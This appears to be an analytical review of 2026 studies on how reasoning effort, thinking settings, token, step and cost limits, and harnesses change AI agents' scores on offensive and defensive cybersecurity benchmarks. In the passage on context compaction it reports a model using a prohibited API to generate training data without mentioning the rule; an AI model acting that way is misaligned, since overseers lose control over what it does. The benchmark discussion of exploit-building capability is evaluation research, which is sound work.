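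When a run's history outgrows the model's context window, the harness has to compact it by replacing the early part with a summary. A model that writes more per turn reaches this point sooner. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) attributes a weak result at high effort to compaction. The benchmark gives an agent ten hours and one GPU to improve a small language model's score on a chosen test. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 15.5 at low effort, 19.7 at medium and 17.2 at high. It used about 1.9 million tokens per run at high effort, nearly twice as many as at medium. Its context window holds 400,000 tokens, so it had to compact more often at high effort.

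This explanation is plausible, but Rank and colleagues infer it from token counts and do not test it directly. The medium score also varied by 8.3 points between runs, far more than the 2.5-point gap. A newer model, GPT-5.3 Codex, improved from 13.8 at medium to 17.8 at high while using 2.8 times as many tokens, so either its summaries were better or compaction was not the main problem.

An agent may lose information it needs when early text drops out of its context. In one PostTrainBench run, the instructions prohibited GPT-5.1 Codex Max from using OpenAI's API to generate training data. The model noted this restriction about two and a half hours in. At around seven hours, after several failed training runs, it used the API anyway without mentioning the rule, probably because the rule was no longer in its context. In the same way, a hacking agent could lose a password it found early in a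 run.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent has to find the one vulnerable page on a website with 45 pages, and it can test one page per turn. The evaluator stops the attempt after 5 million tokens, counting both what the model reads and what it writes. Each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the history at low effort and 8,000 at high effort, including the thinking, the command and its output. The history is never compacted.

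If each turn adds h tokens, the model handles h tokens on the first turn, 2h on the second and so on, because it rereads everything before it. After T turns the total is

h × T × (T + 1) / 2

Setting this against the limit gives the number of turns that the agent can complete:

| Effort | Tokens added per turn | Turns within 5 million tokens | Turns within 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,000 | 70 | 99 |
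| High | 8,000 | 34 | 49 |

Suppose the vulnerable page is the last one the agent tests. With 5 million tokens, the low-effort agent finds it on turn 45 with turns to spare, but the harness stops the high-effort agent after page 34. With 10 million tokens, both succeed.

High effort does worse here because extra thought can't reduce the number of pages to test. On a task that needs insight, high effort could do better. If the low-effort agent would follow false leads for 90 turns and the high-effort agent would find the answer by turn 30, only the high-effort agent would succeed with 5 million tokens. With 10 million, both would succeed again. Under a tight token limit, high effort is the better choice only if it saves enough turns to make up for fitting fewer turns within the limit.

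The effect of higher effort also depends on the kind of limit. Under a 40-turn limit, the high-effort agent would still solve the 30-turn task, because long thoughts don't use up turns. Under a time limit, long thinking leaves less time for the rest of the task, because the model generates its reasoning one token after another. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged about four hours per run at medium effort and five and a half at high. How much an agent can do within a time limit also depends on how fast the servers are. Sun and colleagues multiplied Terminal-Bench's time limits by three for two of their open-weight models, by five for Kimi K3 and by nine for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

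### When high effort solves fewer tasks

GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at xhigh. At xhigh, it failed eight tasks that it had solved at high and solved five that it had failed. Every model that Sun and colleagues tested lost at least one Terminal-Bench task between its lowest and highest effort levels, even when its total went up.

Some of the eight xhigh runs may have hit the time limit or gone wrong through extra work, but some probably failed by chance, because each task had only one run per level. Sun and colleagues checked this against the four-run DeepSWE results, counting a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher level failed. Every model still lost tasks at every step up in effort. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 90 solved tasks at high to 85 at xhigh. But Sun and colleagues describe the rate of these losses as comparable to chance and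 do not claim that more effort made any particular task harder.

*CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) has 600 tasks in which other agents give the model outdated or false reports. The model has to find out what is true, fix the system and finish within a step limit, which was 20 for most models. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the largest drop as effort increased, passing 13.5% of the tasks at low effort, 3.2% at medium and 3.0% at high. The standard errors were 1.4 points or less, so chance can't explain the drop. At high effort it ran out of steps on 89.2% of tasks, and reasoning made up 90.5% of its tokens. Claude Opus 5 ran out on 0.5% of tasks, and reasoning made up 8.8% of its tokens.

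Lai and colleagues conclude that loops of thinking crowded out useful actions. But a step limit doesn't count tokens, so long thoughts alone can't exhaust it. The model must also have wasted steps, and the researchers do report repetitive tool calls. The collapse was also unusual, as Claude Opus 5 scored 23.5% at low effort and 25.2% at high, and Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 13.8% to 20.8%.

The step limit made a large difference to some models. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 12.8% of tasks with 20 steps, 29.2% with 40 and 30.7% with 60. Claude Opus 5 gained less than two percentage points from the extra steps because it rarely needed them. GPT-6 Astra had the best score in the main comparison, at 28.7%, but it averaged 26.1 steps per task, so it apparently had a higher limit than the models it beat, which effort levels alone don't show.

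### Cyber scores rise with the run limit

A run limit can change a model's score on a hacking benchmark even when its effort stays the same. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of the cost of security agents, used DeepSeek V4 Flash's runs on Cybench to calculate how the model would have scored with a lower spending cap. The model solved 86.4% of the challenges with the full $2.10 per attempt, and would have solved 76.1% if the attempts had stopped at $0.80. Both figures come from the same runs, so the cap accounts for the entire ten-point gap.

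AISI and the testing company Irregular found the same effect with much larger limits when they tested models released before and during November 2025 on their private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, and both used compaction or something similar to keep the long runs going. Success rates rose with the limit, and newer models gained more from a higher limit than older ones. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains that evaluators used to assume extra budget would hardly change a result, because most models got stuck early.

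AISI found that success grew roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

Its example is a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings of the token budget, or 5.4 percentage points per doubling. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens. Runs with AISI's 50-million-token limit still cost only around $10 on average.

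AISI can't say exactly how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the harness, and it ran too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely. It also notes that the pattern may not hold for all software engineering. The models it tested are now a year old, but newer ones made better use of long runs, so the effect is probably no smaller today on tests where scores can still rise.

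Beyond some point, raising the limit increases the cost per success, a measure Irregular proposed that divides the total cost of all attempts by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the limit is very low, because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the limit rises, then climbs again once the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already made an unrecoverable mistake. Both organisations saw this pattern on their difficult challenges.

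A tight run limit can make an effort curve look flat or even fall, because the harness cuts off high-effort runs before the extra thought helps. SWE-Bench Pro builds a limit into its scoring by counting a correct repair as a failure if the run cost more than $5. A model's xhigh score therefore includes only repairs from runs that cost $5 or less, and a higher cap could raise it.

Effort also affects how much of the limit a model uses. Raising the limit doesn't help if a run ends before reaching it. In PostTrainBench, agents given 20 hours often stopped before the tenth, and Rank and colleagues gave up on the longer runs. GPT-6 Astra rarely ran out of steps in CLASHarness, and many of its failures came from finishing too early. A model that stops early at low effort might appear to have reached the limit of its ability, when at higher effort it would have kept working and used the larger limit.

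*CT0* (2026), a paper on an AI model for cybersecurity, argues that a Cybench score means little without its budget, which includes samples, reasoning tokens, turns and context. The paper fixes the budget before testing and warns against plotting the best of several extended-thinking attempts beside a single attempt with a fixed budget. AISI also asks evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time. AISI's list leaves out reasoning effort, which affects how many turns a model gets from a budget of 50 million tokens and whether it uses the whole budget.

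## Scores with thinking on and off

The simplest way to see what thinking adds is to run a model on the same tasks once with thinking on and once with it off, keeping the harness and run limits the same. When thinking is on, the model can write reasoning tokens before a reply or command.

That test is hard to run because several of the newest models don't let users turn thinking off, so an evaluator can only compare a lower setting with a higher one. Even at minimal effort, GPT-5 can reason briefly before it acts, so comparing minimal with high effort measures the effect of more thinking rather than the effect of turning thinking on.

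Turning thinking off removes the separate block of reasoning tokens, but the model can still set out a plan in its visible reply, as the Stanford harness required in 2024. Some harnesses also give the model a "think" tool, which has no effect on the machine under attack. The model writes its reasoning as the tool's input, and the harness adds it to the record of the run, where the model can reread it on later turns. This text counts as ordinary output, so a run could contain pages of reasoning but show no reasoning tokens.

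### CyberGym's test of four models

Wang and colleagues compared thinking and non-thinking runs of four models on their 300-task subset of CyberGym. All four worked in OpenHands, an open-source agent harness for software tasks, with at most 100 steps per attempt in both modes. What counted as "without thinking" and "with thinking" differed from model to model:

| Model | Without thinking | With thinking | Change in success rate |
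|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Minimal effort | High effort | 7.7% to 22.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Thinking disabled | Budget of 2,048 tokens per request | Slight gain |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Thinking disabled | Budget of 2,048 tokens per request | Modest gain |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Thinking disabled | Thinking enabled, replies of up to 4,096 tokens | Modest gain |

GPT-5's score rose from 23 of the 300 tasks to 66 with thinking on. Wang and colleagues call the other three models' gains modest and plot their results in a bar chart, but give no figures for them in the text.

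Changing GPT-5's reasoning effort also changed its rank. In the main comparison, on all 1,507 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.9%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 11.9% and GPT-4.1 9.4%. GPT-5 at minimal effort solved 7.8%, less than GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model with no built-in reasoning. At high effort, GPT-5 passed Claude Sonnet 4 and had the best result in the study.

The comparison between GPT-5 and Claude is less controlled than the one between GPT-5's two runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 thought only after a user's message, not after a tool's output, which is most of what an agent reads. Wang and colleagues therefore disabled the API's tool-use feature for both Claude models, with and without thinking. OpenHands presumably took the commands from Claude's text and sent the results back as user messages. Claude may have performed better or worse this way than with its normal tools.

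The team then searched 431 open-source projects for unknown vulnerabilities, running GPT-5 at high effort because that had scored best. GPT-5 found 22 new vulnerabilities, while GPT-4.1 found 7. Based on the minimal-effort score, GPT-4.1 would have looked like the better choice. The team did not run GPT-5 at minimal effort in this search, so it is unclear how many of the 22 GPT-5 would have found with less thinking.

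These scores are from 2025, and models have since scored far higher. Claude Mythos Preview solved 83% of CyberGym in 2026, and Anthropic dropped the benchmark from its system card for the newer Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 because it is saturated.

GPT-5 has scored much higher in other evaluations. Wizwand's *Security Analysis on CyberGym*, a listing of published results, shows GPT-5 at high effort in OpenHands solving 39.4% of tasks in February 2026, compared with 22.0% in Wang and colleagues' evaluation. The listing does not explain the difference, which could come from a higher step limit or a newer version of OpenHands. It also shows GPT-5 at medium effort solving 60.2% in a different harness, SageAgent. If these figures are right, changing the harness can affect scores more than raising effort from minimal to high.

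### Paired tests on capture-the-flag challenges

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Lab ran similar pairs on Cybench's 40 challenges. Each model had one run per challenge, with up to three guesses at the flag and a limit of 30 messages, or about 15 rounds of command and response. The lab also used PACEBench, its own set of 15 simulated attacks on vulnerable servers, some behind a firewall. On PACEBench, each model had up to five attempts per task, and scores ranged from 0 to 100.

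| Comparison | Cybench challenges solved, out of 40 | PACEBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off and on | 0 and 2 | 0 and 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 2 and 7 | 0 and 10.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 8 and 9 | 41.7 and 41.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 1 and 4 | 0 and 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1 | 4 and 10 | 6.7 and 13.3 |

The two Qwen3 models give the cleanest test because Alibaba trained each to work in either mode, so both runs use the same weights and differ only in whether thinking is on. The larger model solved five more challenges with thinking on. The smaller model solved two more and Claude one more, but with one run per challenge, those gains could easily be luck.

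Qwen-2.5-32B and QwQ-32B are separately trained models. Alibaba built QwQ by training Qwen 2.5 further to reason, which may also have made it better at writing code or sticking with a problem, whether or not it thinks before a given command. The difference between one challenge and four therefore reflects both the extra training and the thinking. To separate the two effects, the lab would have had to run QwQ with its thinking suppressed as well. The same problem affects the comparison of DeepSeek V3 with R1, which are also separately trained. These pairs can show that reasoning models are better at hacking than their predecessors, but not how changing a setting affects a model's performance.

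Shanghai AI Lab concludes that reasoning makes a model better at CTF challenges and therefore riskier. It bases this on the three Qwen comparisons, which do point that way. It also lists Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 among the models that benefit. But Claude gained only one challenge on Cybench and nothing on PACEBench, and the lab tested Gemini 2.5 in only one mode. For DeepSeek, the report's conclusion gives V3 25% and R1 7.5%, but its table gives V3 10% and R1 25%.

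The Qwen3 results do support the narrower point that thinking helps a model use what it knows more than it helps it remember. On four tests of security knowledge, Qwen3-8B did slightly worse with thinking on three and slightly better on one. But on the CTF challenges, where it had to try things and respond to the results, it solved two with thinking and none without. Thinking doesn't help on every agent task, though. On GAIA, a set of everyday questions that require web browsing and reading files, Qwen3-32B scored 33.9% without thinking and 26.1% with it.

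The lab's message limit and CyberGym's step limit may both have made thinking look more useful than it would under a cap on total tokens, because the length of a thought doesn't count toward either limit.

Some evaluators compare groups of "reasoning" and "standard" models instead of switching thinking on and off in one model, and the labels can be wrong. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in a newer edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, list Gemini 3 Pro as a standard model, although users can't turn off thinking on Google's Pro models. They report a strong correlation between general reasoning ability and success on Cybench. This is weak evidence of the effect of thinking in any one model, because the models also differ in size, training and age.

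### Why GPT-5 gained more than Claude

Wang and colleagues do not explain why high effort helped GPT-5 so much, beyond noting that OpenAI had found the same pattern on other benchmarks. Their data do make some explanations unlikely:

- **An unusual set of tasks.** GPT-5 at minimal effort solved 7.7% of the 300-task subset and 7.8% of the full benchmark, so the subset was not especially hard for it.
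- **Giving up early.** o4-mini solved only 2.5% of the tasks at medium effort, because it often stopped to ask the user for confirmation and ended the run. The team looked for this in the other models and did not find it.
- **Memory of the answers.** GPT-5 at minimal effort did no better on vulnerabilities that became public before its training data ended (7.7%) than on later ones (8.0%). The team did not repeat this check at high effort.

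The remaining explanations are conjecture. One is that GPT-5 got a larger increase in thinking. Its two settings were the lowest and highest on its scale, whereas Claude went from no thinking to a budget of 2,048 tokens per request, only twice the minimum Anthropic allowed. A budget of 16,000 or 32,000 tokens might have helped Claude more, but Claude may not have used it. Claude Opus 5 rarely came near its cap in Chen and colleagues' robotics study, although that is a much newer model.

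Another possibility is that the two companies' models behave differently when they don't think. Claude may write much of its reasoning in its visible replies, so that turning thinking on mostly moves the reasoning out of those replies. GPT-5 at minimal effort may go straight to the next command, which would explain why it did worse than GPT-4.1, a model that normally works without hidden reasoning. Counting the words each model writes between commands in the non-thinking runs could test this, but Wang and colleagues do not report that count.

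The loss of normal tool use may also have held Claude back, but it is less likely to be the main cause, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained just as little from thinking in Shanghai AI Lab's tests, which used different harnesses and tasks. Thinking did help the model in mathematics. In the same report, its score on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 30% without thinking to 60% with it, though the lab took some of its general scores from a public leaderboard.

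The explanation is probably a mixture of the first two, with GPT-5 starting from an unusually weak baseline and then doing much more thinking than Claude did. If so, the CyberGym test shows that GPT-5's score depends heavily on its effort setting, but it doesn't show that Claude can't benefit from more thinking. Checking this would require running GPT-5 at the effort levels between minimal and high, and Claude with larger thinking budgets.

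### A perfect score with "no thinking"

Claude Mythos Preview is the hardest case to interpret. In the model's system card, Anthropic gives the settings for its cyber benchmarks as "no thinking, default effort, temperature, and top_p". With these settings, the model solved each of 35 Cybench challenges on all 10 attempts and scored 83% on CyberGym.

Mythos Preview could still reason during the professional CTF challenges, so its results don't show that it can solve them without reasoning. Anthropic also gave the model a think tool, which it describes as allowing "interleaved thinking" in tests with more than one turn. Every CTF challenge is such a test, since the model has to run commands and read the output. Mythos Preview could therefore stop after any command, write analysis of any length into the tool, and continue.

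The effort setting still applied, and it defaults to high on most Claude models. The model was therefore probably working at high effort, with the built-in thinking feature off but with a place to write down its reasoning. "No thinking" describes only the built-in feature, since the model could still reason in writing.

Anthropic does not report how often Mythos Preview used the tool or how much it wrote in it. The model probably used it a good deal, or reasoned at length in its visible replies. One reason to think so is that the same settings covered a much harder test, turning crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits. According to *Section 3*, the digest of the card, the model achieved full control of the target program in 72.4% of 250 attempts. It is hard to imagine it choosing among dozens of crashes and building an exploit from one of them without intermediate reasoning.

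The score shows that the built-in thinking feature wasn't necessary for these 35 challenges, but not whether the think tool was. Anthropic could find out by running the model with thinking off and the tool removed, and again with thinking on. CyberGym would be the better place to try this, since the model still failed 17% of the tasks there. It might have solved some of those with thinking on, in which case 83% understates what it could do. Anthropic reports no thinking-on score for either benchmark.

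The settings make more sense for comparisons between Claude models. Anthropic says it used them for all the evaluations in that part of the card, which compares Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.5. The rise on CyberGym from 67% for Opus 4.6 to 83% for Mythos Preview therefore doesn't come from switching thinking on for the newer model, though it could come partly from heavier use of the tool, which the settings leave up to the model.

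Comparisons with other companies' models are riskier. A table might list both GPT-5 at minimal effort and Mythos Preview with "no thinking" under "thinking off", though GPT-5 could use a little hidden reasoning and Mythos Preview could use any amount of visible reasoning. Wang and colleagues' non-thinking runs have a similar problem because OpenHands includes a think tool. Their 17.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 therefore comes from a setup closer to Mythos Preview's than the "non-thinking" label suggests.

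Outside evaluators can't repeat the Mythos Preview set-up on later flagship models such as Claude Fable 5.1, because thinking is always on in those models. Adding a think tool to Fable 5.1 gives it a second place to reason, alongside its built-in thinking.

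## Scores from low to maximum effort

Testing a model at several effort levels shows what each level adds, whereas switching thinking on and off gives only two scores. Only a few published security studies have varied the effort level and kept everything else the same. In those studies, the change in score from the lowest level tested to the highest ranged from a loss of seven percentage points to a gain of seventeen.

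### OpenAI's curves for GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) replaced single scores with effort curves for Sol, Luna and the family's third model, Terra, which sits between them in price. OpenAI reasons that a curve gives a fuller picture of what a model can do and how much effort it needs. The card covers these cyber benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Size | What the model has to do | How OpenAI scored it |
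|---|---|---|---|
| Internal CTFs | 63 challenges | Recover a flag, using a Linux machine with hacking tools | Solve rate |
| CVE-Bench | 34 web applications | Break in without seeing the code or a description of the flaw | pass@1 over three attempts |
| ExploitBench | 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine | Turn the flaw into stronger and stronger attack steps | Share of 16 steps, pooled over five attempts |
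| ExploitGym | 869 known flaws | Build a working exploit and capture a flag | Success rate within two hours and within six |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 183 flaws in JavaScript engines | Find the flaw and trigger it | pass@1 |

OpenAI plots the scores for its own cyber tests as curves and prints only one beside them, Sol's 96.7% on the internal CTFs, so readers have to estimate the others from the charts. OpenAI ranks the models on the CTFs, from best to worst, as Sol, Terra, GPT-5.5, Luna and GPT-5.4. On ExploitGym, Sol is ahead of them all, Terra is close to GPT-5.5, and Luna is close to GPT-5.4. On CVE-Bench, the whole family does slightly better than earlier models.

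Sol's CTF curve has to level off near the top because its 96.7% score leaves only about two challenges unsolved. OpenAI had tried to prevent this by picking challenges that GPT-5.3 Codex, an earlier coding model, rarely solved even with a lot of computing, but the set was still too easy for Sol.

OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra lists each model's best result at any effort level. Sol's best scores were 78.5% on ExploitBench, 30.3% on ExploitGym and 79.1% on SEC-Bench Pro. These are the highest points of three other Sol curves, but they may not match the July charts exactly, because OpenAI warns that its figures for older models can shift a little between documents.

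For ExploitGym and SEC-Bench Pro, OpenAI plots scores against output tokens instead of effort levels. "High" means different amounts of work on different models, and plotting tokens lets readers compare models' scores at the same number of tokens. But output tokens leave out everything the model rereads, which made up most of the cost in the DeepSWE runs, so the charts make high effort look cheaper than it is.

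If a model did worse at high effort than at lower effort under ExploitGym's two-hour limit but not under its six-hour limit, the shorter limit would probably be the reason. An evaluator would then know to raise the limit before concluding that extra thinking hurts performance.

Score-versus-effort curves from different benchmarks can have different slopes just because of how OpenAI counts attempts. ExploitBench credits a model with anything it achieves in any of five attempts. Suppose a model completes some step 30% of the time at low effort and 50% at high effort. Over five independent attempts, its chances rise to 83% and 97%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 14. For a harder step, with chances of 2% and 10%, five attempts raise them to 10% and 41%, so the gap grows from 8 points to 31. CVE-Bench uses pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, which doesn't change the gap in either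 direction.

A reader who only wants to judge whether a model is dangerous can reasonably use its best score across effort levels. OpenAI ruled out its highest risk level, Critical, for GPT-5.6 by giving Sol a lot of compute and having it attack well-protected software. It extended that result to Terra and Luna because they score lower on tests such as the CTFs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) places the newer model at Critical.

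Someone choosing an effort setting needs to see the model's score at each level. The launch post gives GPT-6 Astra's scores, such as 88.0% on SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering test, as "the maximum at any effort". A reader can't tell whether the model needed max effort or reached that score at medium, or whether the same level was best on every test. The best of several scores also tends to be slightly too high, since it is partly the result of luck.

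### Reverse-engineering challenges

*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives scores at several effort levels on CTFs in which the agent has to work out what a compiled program does. The challenges come from NYU CTF Bench, and the harness is D-CIPHER, which Shao and colleagues also used. Each model had one attempt per challenge, with limits of $3 and 30 rounds of planning.

Claude Opus 4.7 did worse as its effort went up. It solved 51.7% at low, 48.3% at high (its default) and 44.8% at extra-high. GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5 did worse at medium than at their starting level, presumably low, and beat their starting scores only at their highest level. Codex went from 24.1% to 34.5% and GPT-5 from 36.4% to 43.6%.

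Opus's three percentages fit 30, 28 and 26 solved challenges out of 58, and Codex's two fit 14 and 20 out of 58. Both models' scores would also fit half as many solved out of 29. GPT-5's scores fit 20 and 24 out of 55. If the total was 58, Opus lost about four challenges between low and extra-high effort. GPT-5 gained about four.

Each model attempted each challenge only once, so a difference of four challenges could be luck. But the models could also plausibly differ because they failed for different reasons. Across the whole study, 85% of Opus's failures came from running out of money, so longer thinking may have left it fewer turns. Codex gave up in 98% of its failures and rarely reached a limit, so it had room to use more effort. When the team raised Opus's limit from $3 to $5, it solved 14% of the 28 challenges it had failed, or about four, so the extra $2 per challenge made about as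 much difference as the effort setting.

Changing the prompt also raised scores. Under the ReAct prompt, which asks the model to write out a thought before every action, Codex rose from 27.6% to 36.2% on the NYU challenges and GPT-5 from 39.0% to 46.6%. Opus rose from 48.3% to 55.2% under a prompt that had it keep a written list of facts and open guesses. These gains are about as large as those from effort. ReAct also makes a model think more, though in its visible replies, so the two changes may partly do the same thing.

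Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that extra money, persistence or effort turns few failures into successes, because the models are limited by ability. In the failed runs on the NYU challenges, the agent usually mapped out the program but did not understand the part that mattered. It recognised the program's main algorithm in 46% of failed runs and 76% of successful ones. It worked out the exact conditions that a correct input must meet in 19% of failed runs and 49% of successful ones.

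### Finding flaws in source code

High effort helped a model get past the same obstacle in a different task. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points an agent to one branch in a real C or C++ program, a place where the code goes one way or the other depending on a condition. The agent has to write an input that makes the program take that branch. Hackers looking for flaws need the same skill, because most flaws lie behind conditions that ordinary inputs never meet.

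Shi and colleagues ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight Chinese model, in the Claude Code harness on 60 tasks, with one attempt and up to 24 hours for each. They tested one version in which the agent could check how close its input had come, and another in which it had only the source code. With feedback, GLM-5.1 passed 25.0% of the tasks at low effort, 28.3% at medium and 38.3% at high. Without feedback, it passed 6.7%, 3.3% and 18.3%.

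Their results also show at which step the extra effort helped:

| Effort | With feedback: reached the right function | With feedback: passed | Without feedback: reached the right function | Without feedback: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 47 of 60 | 15 | 34 of 60 | 4 |
| Medium | 50 of 60 | 17 | 33 of 60 | 2 |
| High | 46 of 60 | 23 | 37 of 60 | 11 |

With feedback, high effort did not help GLM-5.1 reach the right function. But once there, it met the condition half the time at high effort, compared with about a third of the time at low and medium. Without feedback, the rates were 30% at high effort and 12% at low. These results roughly fit the idea that thinking helps more with reasoning backwards from a condition to an input than with searching through files.

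The study's main comparison makes these results less certain. There, every model ran at its default effort, and GLM-5.1 passed 14 tasks with feedback and 1 without. Both numbers are lower than the corresponding scores at all three levels in the effort test, although the default should match one of those levels. If the default is low, the two sets of runs agree fairly well, with 14 and 15 passes with feedback and 1 and 4 without. If the default is high, as on most Claude models, the same settings gave 14 passes with feedback in one set of runs and 23 in the other, and most of the apparent effect of effort could be variation between runs.

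The effort level also affects how GLM-5.1 ranks against other models. At its default level, it scored 23.3% with feedback, the lowest of the seven models that the team ran in Claude Code. A score of 38.3% would have placed it third if the other six had stayed at their defaults. The harness mattered even more. In Terminus 2, a simpler harness, GLM-5.1 passed only 1.7% of the tasks with feedback.

*SBVUL* (2026) tests newer models on a task closer to code review. The model reads pairs of functions, one vulnerable and one repaired, and marks the statements that cause the vulnerability. The method's first phase is designed to miss as little as possible, even if it raises many false alarms. The main measure is the hit rate, presumably the share of vulnerable functions in which the model marks at least one of the right statements.

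On 49 pairs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a hit rate of 67% at medium effort and 78% at xhigh, a gain of about five functions. Its precision, the share of marked statements that were right, rose from 7.1% to 11.0%. The xhigh run took 6.7 times as long and cost 4.7 times as much.

Claude Opus 5.5 improved even more on the first 30 of these pairs, from 80% at medium to 97% at xhigh, which is also a gain of about five functions. But its precision fell. More effort made Sonnet better at telling good code from bad, while Opus may have found more flaws partly by marking more code as flawed. The hit rate alone would not show whether that is an improvement, because that depends on how much harm a false alarm does.

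DeepSeek V4.1's hit rate was 59% with thinking off and higher at its high effort level, which the paper treats as equivalent to medium on the two Claude models. Raising effort from high to max did not improve it further.

### Defensive work

So far, effort seems to matter less for defenders who use these models. *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can turn a written report about an attack into a rule that detects it. The Microsoft team staged attacks on its own machines and recorded the logs. The agent reads the report, searches the logs and writes the rule. The quality of the rule counts for 65% of the score, and intermediate steps, such as finding the right report, count for the rest.

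The team ran GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 at three effort levels on 50 tasks, with the same simple agent and a limit of 70 messages. These are the average scores as a share of the maximum, with the average number of reasoning tokens per task:

| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.1% (1,857 tokens) | 57.2% (4,858) | 56.3% (6,729) |
| GPT-5.1 | 37.3% (1,026 tokens) | 51.3% (7,745) | 49.5% (17,359) |
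| GPT-5.2 | 49.0% (1,123 tokens) | 57.2% (3,095) | 55.1% (5,701) |

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that medium is consistently the best level, and they suggest that the models overthink at high. The advantage of medium over low is convincing for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, at 14 and 8 points. The advantage over high is only one or two points, and each score has a standard error of about three. Medium beat high in all three generations, but that would happen by chance one time in eight if the two levels were equally good. In a second set of GPT-5 runs, apparently on half of the tasks, medium scored 55.6%, low 54.8% and high 53.5%. The safest reading is that effort level made very little difference for GPT-5 here, and that going above medium gained nothing on any of the three models.

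Reasoning token counts help explain why GPT-5.1 has the largest gap. At low effort, it used about half as many reasoning tokens as GPT-5. At medium, it used 7.5 times as many as at low, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 each used less than three times as many.

The share of tasks in which GPT-5.1 ran at least two successful log searches rose from 42% at medium effort to 56% at high, and for GPT-5.2 it rose from 72% to 84%. GPT-5.1 also used 73% more tokens in total. But the part of the score that measures the finished rule fell slightly for both models. Some high-effort runs may have reached the message limit, since GPT-5.2 averaged 35 steps at high effort and a step usually takes at least two messages.

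*Beyond Success Rate* has a similar result from another kind of defensive work. Its agents answered 31 questions about a staged attack by searching logs in Splunk, a program that security teams use for this. GPT-5.5 ran three times on each question at its default effort and three times at high, with a spending limit of $2.10. It earned 81.0% of the available points at the default, with 84 of 93 answers correct, and 81.4% at high, with 85 correct. The high-effort runs made 7% more tool calls and cost 14% more.

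The change may be so small for several reasons. The default for GPT-5.5 is probably medium, so this test covers only one step up. GPT-5.5 could also earn 54.9% of the points from the questions alone, without tools, so effort could affect only part of the score. The paper's own explanation is that investigations depend on searching the right logs, and that an agent that has missed the important field doesn't recover with more effort. The small change in tool calls fits this explanation.

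Chakraborty and colleagues also mention CyberSOCEval, an earlier benchmark of malware analysis and threat intelligence, on which reasoning models gained less than in coding and mathematics. That comparison is between different models, so it is weaker evidence about the effort setting.

### The tests side by side

The table below lists these tests and Wang and colleagues' run of GPT-5 on CyberGym. It omits the GPT-5.6 curves because OpenAI published them without numbers for each level. The last column gives the change in percentage points from the lowest level tested to the highest.

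| Task | Model | Harness and limits | Score at each level | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger a known flaw, 300 tasks | GPT-5 | OpenHands, 100 steps | minimal 7.7%, high 22.0% | +14 |
| Reverse-engineering CTFs, probably 58 | Claude Opus 4.7 | D-CIPHER, $3, 30 rounds | low 51.7%, high 48.3%, extra-high 44.8% | −7 |
| Reverse-engineering CTFs, probably 58 | GPT-5.3 Codex | D-CIPHER, $3, 30 rounds | baseline 24.1%, medium lower, highest 34.5% | +10 |
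| Reverse-engineering CTFs, probably 55 | GPT-5 | D-CIPHER, $3, 30 rounds | baseline 36.4%, medium lower, highest 43.6% | +7 |
| Reach a branch with feedback, 60 tasks | GLM-5.1 | Claude Code, 24 hours | low 25.0%, medium 28.3%, high 38.3% | +13 |
| Reach a branch without feedback, 60 tasks | GLM-5.1 | Claude Code, 24 hours | low 6.7%, medium 3.3%, high 18.3% | +12 |
| Mark vulnerable code, 49 pairs | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | SBVUL, first phase | medium 67%, xhigh 78% | +11 |
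| Mark vulnerable code, 30 pairs | Claude Opus 5.5 | SBVUL, first phase | medium 80%, xhigh 97% | +17 |
| Mark vulnerable code, 49 pairs | DeepSeek V4.1 | SBVUL, first phase | none 59%, high above 59%, max no worthwhile gain | unclear |
| Write detection rules, 50 tasks | GPT-5 | Inspect, 70 messages | low 54.1%, medium 57.2%, high 56.3% | +2 |
| Write detection rules, 50 tasks | GPT-5.1 | Inspect, 70 messages | low 37.3%, medium 51.3%, high 49.5% | +12 |
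| Write detection rules, 50 tasks | GPT-5.2 | Inspect, 70 messages | low 49.0%, medium 57.2%, high 55.1% | +6 |
| Investigate an attack, 31 questions | GPT-5.5 | Inspect, $2.10, three attempts | default 81.0%, high 81.4% | 0 |

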